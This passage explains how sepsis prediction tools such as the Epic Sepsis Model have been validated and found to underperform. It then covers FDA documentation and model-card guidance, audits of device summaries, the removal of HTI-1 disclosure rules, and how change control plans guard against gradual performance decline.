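In silent running, the tool scores current patients but the people treating them don't see the scores. This tests the live data feed, with its late results and missing values. It also prevents alerts from influencing the outcomes used to judge the tool, which is hard to avoid once the tool is in use. A sepsis alert may prompt a clinician to order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders count towards the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues (2026) used. They acknowledged that this could have inflated their accuracy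 figures, although sepsis rates had stayed close to historical levels. They would have preferred to test the old and new versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Studies of clinicians with and without the tool show whether it changes their decisions and whether wrong output misleads them. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, flawed AI advice lowered physicians' diagnostic scores, though the comparison was with correct advice rather than no advice. The trial used written cases, so it could not measure effects on patients, and participants may behave differently when they know researchers are scoring them.

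Only a randomized trial in actual care can give direct evidence, without adjusting for differences between groups, that using a tool improves patients' outcomes. In a trial published in 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues randomized 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland to usual sepsis care, either alone or with a sepsis flag and a notification to the emergency department's pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the flag group spent more days alive and out of the hospital. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together in one emergency department, so it cannot show how much the software contributed or whether another hospital would see the same benefit. Trials are also slow and expensive, and the maker may update the model before the results appear.

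The flag came from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, in which other researchers were finding serious weaknesses. The flag could still have helped, because a score's benefit depends on whether staff act on it as well as on its accuracy. Even a mediocre score can speed up treatment if it brings a pharmacist into the case.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems added a sepsis model to the electronic record software it sells to many US hospitals. The model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 to 20 minutes, and Epic suggested alerting clinicians at a threshold between 5 and 8. Epic had built and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted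 it before independent researchers had published a validation.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a hospitalization as septic if it met federal surveillance criteria, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%).

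Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients. Epic and its partners had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33% sensitivity), even though it raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations (6,971). Specificity was 83% and positive predictive value was 12%.

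Wong and colleagues (2021) also looked for patients whom the model could have helped. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. They were 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, not 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, as news reports said. The hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flagged hospitalizations for each of these 183 patients.

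Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how sepsis was defined. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss some cases. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition of little clinical use.

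Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning that should come before use. It said a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It also argued that the model could have helped the 183 patients and that customers could see the full formula.

Each hospital has to choose its own threshold, as Epic said. But Michigan's threshold, which caught 33% of cases, was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have caught fewer. The AUC covers every possible threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised it above 0.63. Refitting the model to local data might have raised it, and Epic added that capability in its next version.

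### Predictions that came after the diagnosis

A second Michigan study looked at when the model made its correct predictions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, analyzed 77,582 hospitalizations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They calculated the model's performance three times, leaving out more of the late predictions each time.

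| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUC is no better than chance. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the formal criteria. Some of these orders can feed into the model, so its score may rise because a clinician already suspects sepsis. This is *label leakage*, in which the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is meant to predict. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*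 (2024).

Early predictions are also based on less data, which could explain part of the drop. But a warning is most useful before clinicians have recognized the problem, and a validation study that includes later predictions cannot show whether the tool warns them that early. The claim therefore has to specify the timing of the prediction as well as the disease.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston. The model raised alerts in 7,183 encounters, and 2,253 of those patients (31%) had sepsis. The median warning time was zero minutes, and when the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window, the positive predictive value was 7.6% and sensitivity was 14.7%.

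### The second version

Epic started work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version combines many decision trees, and Epic can tune it on each hospital's past data. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organizations still used the original.

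Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. They collected the scores as the model produced them in live use. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases included in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
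| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old model, running silently in the background, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version still had AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, which marked clinicians' own recognition of sepsis. The leakage that had undermined the first version was therefore much less of a problem.

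False alarms remained common. At the four sites, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced their number but could not make them more accurate.

The excluded cases in the table are patients who developed sepsis in their first hour. The researchers left them out because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if no blood count is available. Counting them as missed, as in FDA's worst-case analysis, would lower sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. The study did not examine whether the new model reduced deaths.

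### Why a result may not carry to another hospital

The four sites show that adjusting for prevalence is not enough. A buyer at MetroHealth who applied the local sepsis rate of 1.8% to Michigan's sensitivity and specificity would expect a positive predictive value of about 6%. The actual figure was 20%, because specificity was much higher at MetroHealth. Thresholds also differed between sites. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many or far too few alerts.

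The differences arise partly because hospitals treat different patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported on an earlier study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. Very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs and blood tests for other reasons, which makes sepsis harder to distinguish. In the 2026 study, performance was better where more cases began in the emergency department and weaker at the two sites made up only of specialist referral hospitals.

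Hospital routines also affect how a model performs. Some hospitals get blood counts back within an hour more reliably than others, so the model can score more of their patients early. A model that uses clinicians' orders as inputs also depends on when clinicians tend to place them.

Published figures also differ because studies use different methods. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external studies. The lowest value matches the Kamran analysis that excluded all predictions after treatment began, so it reflects a stricter test as well as any difference between hospitals. A review by Northwell Health researchers found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic responded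 that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that the call for local validation matched its own guidance.

### Whether local validation is affordable

Epic and its critics therefore agree that hospitals should validate such tools locally, but many don't, as Wong and colleagues (2026) noted. The usual objection is cost, since local validation takes data scientists, clinicians to review records, and access to the model, and thousands of hospitals would be repeating similar work. Small hospitals also need longer to collect enough cases. One with 5,000 adult encounters a year and a sepsis rate of 2% sees about 100 cases a year, so it would need almost 17 months to collect the 139 cases in the first calculation.

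An editorial published with the 2021 study accepted the cost and argued that health systems must employ people who can evaluate models, just as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. It also warned that a hospital might be unable to validate complex models alone. In that case, it said, developers should publish the variables, the results and the settings in which they obtained them, or provide code and data on request, as Fierce Healthcare reported.

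Another response is to share the work of validation through a national network of health AI assurance laboratories, which Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed in *JAMA* in 2024. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, has promoted the idea. Each laboratory would test tools on data from several institutions and publish the results, so that a small hospital could consult them before buying. No federal rule requires makers or hospitals to use such a laboratory.

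Shared testing would probably have exposed the leakage in the first Epic model, because detecting it requires only the times of scores and orders. It could not have identified the right threshold for each hospital, such as 14 for Michigan and 37 for Emory. Each hospital would still have to choose its threshold and check that its own data reach the tool correctly.

That remaining work can be fairly modest. A hospital can run the tool silently for a few weeks, count the alerts and the missing inputs, and have clinicians review 100 flagged patients. If 20 of them have the condition, the positive predictive value is 20%, give or take about 8 points. This is enough to show whether the alerts are manageable. Estimating how many cases the tool misses also requires a review of patients without flags, and at a prevalence of 2%, the reviewers would have to read a great many records to find a few missed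 cases.

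## Documenting the tool, and what published documents leave out

Until a hospital tests an AI-enabled device itself, it can rely only on the maker's documents. The maker prepares three sets for different readers. The marketing submission goes to FDA in confidence, and much of it comes from the design file that the maker keeps under its quality system. The labeling is for users and legally includes the manual and any other written or graphic material that accompanies the device. FDA posts the public summary on its website after most authorizations.

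FDA's most detailed advice on all three is its life-cycle guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which was still a draft in October 2026. FDA took comments until April 7, 2025, as Al-Faruque reported, and then gave the draft a fairly low priority. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts it on the B-list, which is for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. It moved to the top list only in October 2026, according to Taylor. The final version will not be binding either, although some of the labeling and summary rules it explains are.

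### What goes into each document

The draft's main recommendations for an AI-enabled device are:

| | Submission to FDA | Labeling for users | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Users, setting, workflow and degree of automation, with screens or a video | What the output means and how to use it | How AI serves the intended use |
| Model | Detailed description of the model and its development | Inputs and a high-level account of the method | Type of model and its limitations |
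| Data | Sources, reference standard and separation of test data | Sources, sites, sample size and demographics | Sources, size, demographics and independence of test data |
| Performance | Study protocols, analysis plans and full results | Results with confidence intervals, by subgroup and by alert threshold | Statistical confidence and uncertainty |
| Risk | Risk management file and security tests | All known limitations | Limitations of the model |
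| After release | Monitoring plan, where the maker relies on one | Monitoring tools, where users need them | How the maker will update the model |

The submission should be far more detailed than the other two. If a sepsis tool has an adjustable alert threshold, FDA wants to know who can change it, whether it applies to one patient or a whole hospital network, and how users can tell which setting is active. The study report should account for every enrolled patient and explain any departure from the protocol. The risk management file should cover software faults and user errors, including errors caused by missing or unclear information. The maker should at least test security by feeding the software malformed inputs and trying to break into it.

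FDA does not see the whole design file. When it reviews a 510(k), it generally doesn't assess whether the company complies with the quality system rules, so it may learn of a failed early test only if it inspects the company.

By law, the labeling of a prescription device must enable a licensed practitioner to use the device safely for its intended purpose. FDA suggests that the maker of an AI-enabled device can help meet this requirement by describing the model, the data behind it and its performance. The labeling may also have to define terms, because a maker and a hospital may both have a field called "sex" when one records sex at birth and the other self-reported sex. FDA also recommends explaining what happens when an input is missing, and mentioning limitations that are not serious enough for a formal warning, such as scarce training data on a rare form of the disease.

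The legal standard for the public summary depends on the route to market. For premarket approval, FDA must publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information behind its decision. A 510(k) summary must be detailed enough to explain why the device is substantially equivalent to its predicate. Instead of a 510(k) summary, the maker can file a statement promising to supply the safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. In every case the maker can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

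### FDA's example of a public summary

FDA suggests that makers put a *model card* in the labeling or the public summary. A model card is a short, standardized description of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. It is optional. FDA's draft includes a completed example in a fictional 510(k) summary for software that screens for "Disease X" using a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

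The example shows how useful such a document can be. The fictional maker tested the software on 25,000 patients from five health systems and found a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%. The summary then converts these percentages into numbers of patients. If 20% of patients have the disease, the software will correctly flag about 168 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 136.

The card also lists the patients the maker excluded from the study, including everyone with a pacemaker. The indications for use do not mention pacemakers, so a hospital that read only the indications could run the software on patients for whom there is no evidence.

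But the example also has a flaw that a real buyer could easily miss. A table compares the new software's sensitivity of 87% with its predicate's 82%. The 87% comes from data the maker set aside during development. The independent validation study gave 84%, which is inside the predicate's confidence interval of 78% to 85%. Elsewhere in the same document, FDA warns makers not to confuse development with validation, but its example uses the development figure in the comparison that matters most for a 510(k).

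### A model card for a sepsis tool

The card below follows FDA's pattern and describes an invented sepsis tool with made-up figures. FDA's card gives only overall accuracy and leaves subgroup results to other parts of the summary. This one includes them because a buyer may read nothing else.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, released March 2026; the model does not change between releases |
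| Intended use | Flags adults in the emergency department who are likely to have sepsis within 24 hours, for review by a physician or nurse; not for ruling sepsis out |
| Inputs | Age, vital signs and 12 blood tests; no score without a blood count |
| Training data | 120,000 encounters at three hospitals, 2019–2022 |
| Validation data | Archived records of 20,000 encounters at five other hospitals, 2024; 800 with sepsis (4%) |
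| Reference standard | Published sepsis criteria; two physicians who could not see the output settled doubtful cases |
| Results at a threshold of 30, counting only flags before the first treatment order | Sensitivity 78% (75–81%); specificity 90%; positive predictive value 25% (23–26%) |
| Sensitivity by age | Under 65: 80% (75–84%); 65–79: 78% (73–82%); 80 and over: 75% (69–80%) |
| Sensitivity by race | Black patients: 70% (61–77%), from 120 cases; all others: 79% (76–82%) |
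| Sensitivity by hospital | 71% to 84% |
| Limits | Not tested in children, pregnancy or intensive care; septic patients without a score count as missed |
| Monitoring | Monthly alert counts and quarterly accuracy checks, sent to each hospital |

The lower sensitivity for Black patients is the most important finding on this card. The estimate comes from only 120 cases, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 9 points, but a hospital with many Black patients should still ask the maker about it before buying. The hospital should also recalculate the positive predictive value using its own sepsis rate.

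The results on the card exclude flags raised after treatment began. The first Epic model did no better than chance when tested this way, so a card with this entry would have shown its main weakness. FDA's list for labeling has no specific item for the timing of predictions, so a maker could follow the list and still omit timing, which matters most for a warning tool.

### What audits of public summaries have found

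Researchers have compared the published summaries of authorized AI-enabled devices with what a buyer would need to know. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and stated that there was none for 218 (24%). For the other 180 (20%), the summaries did not make clear whether there was one. The summaries identified only 8% of the 505 studies as prospective, and 29% of the studies gave data by sex.

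Other audits found similar gaps. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found that the documents for 692 devices gave study participants' ages in about 18% of cases and their race or ethnicity in about 4%. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined 691 devices and found no training sample size for about half of them and no demographic information for about 95%. The two audits covered almost the same number of devices from much the same period, so one probably found ages for 18% and the other any demographic information for only 5% because the teams differed in what they accepted as reporting. The general pattern therefore deserves more weight than the exact percentages. An older audit of 130 devices, *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021),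 found no public report of testing at more than one site for 93 of them.

Monitoring plans are also rare in public documents. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Muralidharan and colleagues give the same percentage for prospective studies after release, a narrower category. A company can monitor a device without running such a study, so 9% may underestimate how many companies have plans.

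These audits count what makers reported, which can differ greatly from what they did. A maker may have tested a tool at five hospitals and mentioned none of them, or given FDA subgroup results only in the confidential submission. Monitoring plans may also go unreported. FDA generally requires one in a 510(k) only when the special controls for that type of device include it. The controls for sepsis tools do, so both makers must have a plan, whether or not it appears in a public summary. Windecker's 218 devices are the clearest evidence of work not done, but even those makers may have tested the software in other ways, such as on a laboratory bench.

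An agency can check AI tools without publishing what it finds. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot, AI vendors in six states help decide whether Medicare will approve a treatment in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in the first three months the Medicare agency sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, without announcing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. WISeR is not a medical device, but a buyer of any decision-support tool would want to know how often people overturned its output.

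### Why the summaries are thin

Trade secrecy explains some of the omissions. A company that has spent years assembling training data has reason to hide where the data came from and how it built the model. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason for leaving out the number of test hospitals or the patients' ages, because a competitor could not use either to copy the model.

The 510(k) route probably explains more. About 96% of AI-enabled devices reached the market this way, and their summaries only have to explain equivalence to a predicate. A maker can do that with a table comparing intended uses, inputs and overall accuracy. Makers also have little reason to volunteer more, since publishing a weakness in one patient group could lose them sales to competitors that report nothing.

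Critics object that a hospital needs to know whether the tool will work on its own patients, with its own laboratory and staff, and that a statement of equivalence to an older tool hardly helps. A large hospital can refuse to buy until the maker supplies the missing results, but a small one has less bargaining power. FDA could reduce this difference by having the results published, which would take little extra work because makers already prepare most of the information for the submission.

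### The federal disclosure rule and its removal

The HTI-1 rule for certified record systems has given hospitals some of this information for less than two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification program, which hospitals rely on to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. The rule, which ONC (2024) published in January 2024, required developers to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, that they supplied as part of a certified system. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified record systems.

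Developers had until December 31, 2024 to comply with the HTI-1 rule. The required information included who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training and test data, whether it used demographic data, and its validation, performance and maintenance plans. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that users had to be able to see this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

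ONC has now removed both duties. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026, and the disclosure and risk management requirements end on December 28. The proposed version would have eliminated 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). The final rule cut only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still removed the model card requirements.

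Nonalgorithmic summarizes ONC's three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and does not show what the cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record systems, was broadly pleased with the final rule.

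A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that bedside clinicians were never the main readers, because hospital purchasing, safety and governance staff use the information to choose tools and later check whether they perform as promised. This answers ONC's first reason well. A bedside nurse cannot choose a different sepsis tool, so whether the nurse opens the card is a poor measure of its value.

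ONC's third reason is also weak for software outside FDA's review, a group that FDA's January 2026 guidance widened. From December 28, a hospital that buys such a tool as part of its record system will depend mainly on its contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every update.

### Whether disclosure changes what users do

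There is little evidence on this question. FDA asserts that research has shown model cards can increase users' trust and understanding. Understanding is useful, but more trust helps patients only if the tool is trustworthy. In the experiments on wrong advice, physicians already trusted faulty output too much, and a well-presented card could make that worse.

According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. But ONC published its proposal in December 2025, only a year after developers had to have the cards ready, which left little time to study whether the cards helped hospitals choose better tools. A fair test would give hospital committees the same tools with and without cards and see whether the cards led them to reject the weaker ones.

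The first Epic model suggests that disclosure can help researchers check a tool's performance but does not ensure that hospitals will notice its weaknesses. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model even though, according to Epic, customers could see its full formula. A card with Epic's own AUC would have been accurate under Epic's definition of sepsis, and most hospitals would have had no reason to doubt it. But because Epic and its partners had reported a figure, the Michigan researchers could compare it with their own and show that the model fell short.

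## Planning changes before they are made

The model card for the invented sepsis tool describes version 2.1. If the maker retrains the model next year, the card's performance figures will be out of date. The maker will also probably need a new 510(k) unless FDA has already authorized the retraining in a predetermined change control plan (change plan).

### What the law allows

Section 515C, the 2022 provision behind these plans, appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*. It covers all devices, including those without software. If a change follows an authorized plan, the maker of a cleared device does not have to file a new 510(k), and the maker of an approved device does not have to file the supplement normally required for a change that affects safety or effectiveness.

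The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak product authorized by promising to improve it later. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. FDA may require the plan to include labeling, performance requirements for the changes, and a requirement to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

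Section 515C also limits which version can serve as a predicate. A company that names the sepsis tool as its predicate must compare its own product with the version FDA reviewed, not one the maker later produced under the plan. Otherwise, FDA could clear new devices because they resemble software it had never examined. An updated version can become a predicate once it has gone through its own 510(k).

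FDA reissued its December 2024 guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. FDA's page for the reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lists no changes. Any differences are probably small, because *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan, the same six example devices and a flowchart on the same page as before.

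A maker with a device already on the market has to file a new submission to add a plan. FDA does not accept a first plan in a Special 510(k), a shorter route for changes to a maker's own device, although it may accept revisions to an existing plan that way. Baumhardt (2025) regretted this restriction in *Small Change*. An official explained in FDA's January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that a Special 510(k) may not provide enough information to review a first plan. If FDA and the maker cannot agree on the plan, the maker can withdraw it and FDA can still authorize the device.

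### The three parts of a plan

The first part is the description of modifications. FDA recommends that it cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These may include better performance from retraining on new data, new sources of an input (such as another make of scanner), or better performance for a particular group within the existing patient population. The maker also states how often it expects to make each change, whether a person or the software will make it, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. All changes have to stay within the intended use.

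The second part is the modification protocol, which explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- **Data management.** The maker describes how it will collect new data, determine each patient's true condition, and keep the test data away from the developers.
- **Retraining.** The maker identifies the parts of the model that may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.
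- **Performance evaluation.** The maker sets the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. It compares each new version with both the original and the last version, and checks that nothing else has become worse.
- **Update procedures.** The maker explains how it will release the update, inform users, revise the labeling and monitor the results. FDA also asks whether users can decline an update and whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version.

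The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and how the tests in the protocol control those risks. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, because two changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together.

The maker keeps the test results for each update in its own files. FDA may see them during an inspection and expects a summary of past changes with the next submission, but it does not intend to review again whether changes made under the plan were adequate. Nobody outside the company will normally check an update before patients are exposed to it, so the acceptance criteria have to be precise from the start.

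### A plan for the sepsis tool

Two of FDA's examples provide a pattern for the sepsis tool. In one, the maker of patient-monitoring software plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a preset margin of the original version's. In the other, the maker of skin-lesion software plans to extend it to phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification.

Version 2.1 of the sepsis tool has a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 90% at an alert threshold of 30. The plan permits two changes:

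- **Change A.** Retrain the model on newer emergency department data, at most once a year, to reduce false flags. The inputs and the threshold stay the same.
- **Change B.** Accept blood counts from additional models of laboratory analyzer, if they report the same measurements in the same units. The model stays the same.

The maker carries out both changes manually and gives every hospital the same version. FDA recommends a *traceability table*, which links each change to the methods that support it. This table's performance row also contains the acceptance criteria.

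| | A: Retraining | B: New analyzers |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | 40,000 new encounters, about 1,600 with sepsis, at five hospitals that supplied no training data; reference standard as for version 2.1 | 500 blood samples, half from flagged patients, each run on an accepted analyzer and on the new one |
| Retraining | Model weights only; triggered by 100,000 new training encounters or by drift | None |
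| Performance evaluation | Sensitivity: less than 2 points below version 2.1 and the last version (lower end of 95% interval). Specificity: more than 1 point above version 2.1 (lower end). No age or racial group more than 3 points below version 2.1 in sensitivity (estimate) | Same result, flag or no flag, in more than 95% of samples (lower end of 95% interval) |
| Update procedures | New model card 30 days before release; monthly checks; return to the last version if they show a fault | New list of accepted analyzers; check of the first 100 results at each hospital |

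Suppose the maker retrains the model for the first time and tests both versions on the same 1,600 patients with sepsis. Version 2.1 detects 1,248 of them (78%). The new version misses 52 of those 1,248 but detects 44 that version 2.1 missed, for a total of 1,240 (77.5%). The difference is −0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 0.7, so the new version meets the sensitivity criterion. If it had missed 60 and gained 36, the difference would be −1.5 points, with an interval from −2.7 to −0.3. The new version would then fail because, although the estimated loss is under 2 points, the data would not rule out a loss of more than 2.

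The new version must also reduce false alarms. If specificity rises from 90% to 92%, the tool will wrongly flag about 77 of every 1,000 patients instead of 96. The test needs twice as many encounters as the study on the original model card, because it takes many cases to show that two versions differ by less than 2 points.

The impact assessment has to consider the two changes together. A new analyzer might report slightly higher white cell counts, and a retrained model might give those counts more weight. Each change could pass its own test, yet a hospital with both could get many more false alerts. The maker should therefore repeat the analyzer test on every retrained model. It should also report results at several thresholds, because retraining can shift the scores, and a hospital that alerts at 25 cannot rely on a test done at 30.

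The plan does not cover extending the tool to intensive care. The intended use is limited to the emergency department, so the extension needs a new submission even if the maker has good data from intensive care patients. FDA reaches the same conclusion in its example of an optical imaging system whose maker wants to release a model that uses data from patients outside the intended population.

### Deciding whether a change is covered

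Before releasing a change, the maker checks whether the plan lists it, and then whether the work followed the plan's methods and met its criteria. If so, the maker records the change in its quality system and releases it. The ordinary rules apply to a change that the plan does not list, and a minor one may need no submission. If the plan lists the change but the maker has departed from the protocol, FDA considers a new submission likely to be necessary.

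FDA illustrates the last case with software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker had planned to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, but had to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needed a new submission even though the plan listed the change. Without this requirement, a maker could choose a new definition after seeing the data and make almost any update look successful. The studies of the Epic model show how much a different definition of sepsis can alter the results.

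If an update fails its tests, the maker has to record the failure and must not release the update. Baumhardt pointed out that the final guidance applies this only to an "unresolvable failure". The maker may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable when, for example, a damaged data file spoiled the test. But the maker itself investigates the cause, and a company that finds an excuse to retest after every failure will eventually pass by chance.

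According to FDA, deviating from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms that here mean roughly that the company is selling it without the authorization it needs. Federal law prohibits shipping such a device across state lines, and FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. Leaving a planned change undone, or filing a new submission for it, does not count as a deviation.

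### How small losses add up

Acceptance criteria like those in the sepsis plan let a new version be slightly worse on one measure, because no study of practical size can prove that two versions are exactly equal. Over several updates, these small losses can add up. For example, if a tool starts with a sensitivity of 0.90 and each update is allowed to lose up to 0.02 compared with the previous version, five updates can lower the sensitivity to 0.80. The tool would then miss 200 of every 1,000 septic patients instead of 100, although every update had passed. If the maker instead compares each update with the original version, the sensitivity cannot fall below 0.88 without an update failing the test.

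Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) used simulations to study whether it would also affect AI devices. They allowed a new version to be up to 5 points worse in either sensitivity or specificity if it was better in the other, and tried several rules for approving updates.

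In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. A maker could propose such updates in good faith, for instance by simplifying the model or using fewer inputs. Each looks acceptable by itself, but every two consecutive updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity at the end of 50 runs.

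| Rule for approving updates | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with all earlier approved versions | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each new version only with the last one failed in the first simulation, as expected from the arithmetic. In the second, comparing only with the original did worse, because the original was a poor model and a much better version could lose most of its gains without performing worse than it.

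FDA's recommendation to compare each update with both the original and the previous version avoids the worst of these results, but a tool can still lose earlier gains. Suppose updates raise a tool's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.94. Three more updates could then lower it to 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, with each version within 0.02 of the previous one and none more than 0.02 below the original. The rule in the last row of the table would stop the decline at 0.92. The maker of the sepsis tool could get much the same protection by also comparing each update with the best earlier version.

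Repeated testing also produces errors by chance. If a test has a 5% probability of passing an unacceptable update, the probability that at least one of 20 such updates will pass is 64% when they are tested independently. The rule in the last row of the table therefore divides a fixed allowance for error among all the tests in a period, so each test becomes stricter when the maker proposes more updates.

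This protection delays good updates. Feng and colleagues also simulated a maker whose every proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.682 with no updates, 0.753 under the strict rule, 0.771 under a rule that compared each proposal only with the last version, and 0.790 when every proposal was approved. The strict rule therefore lost fairly little sensitivity compared with the gain from updating at all.

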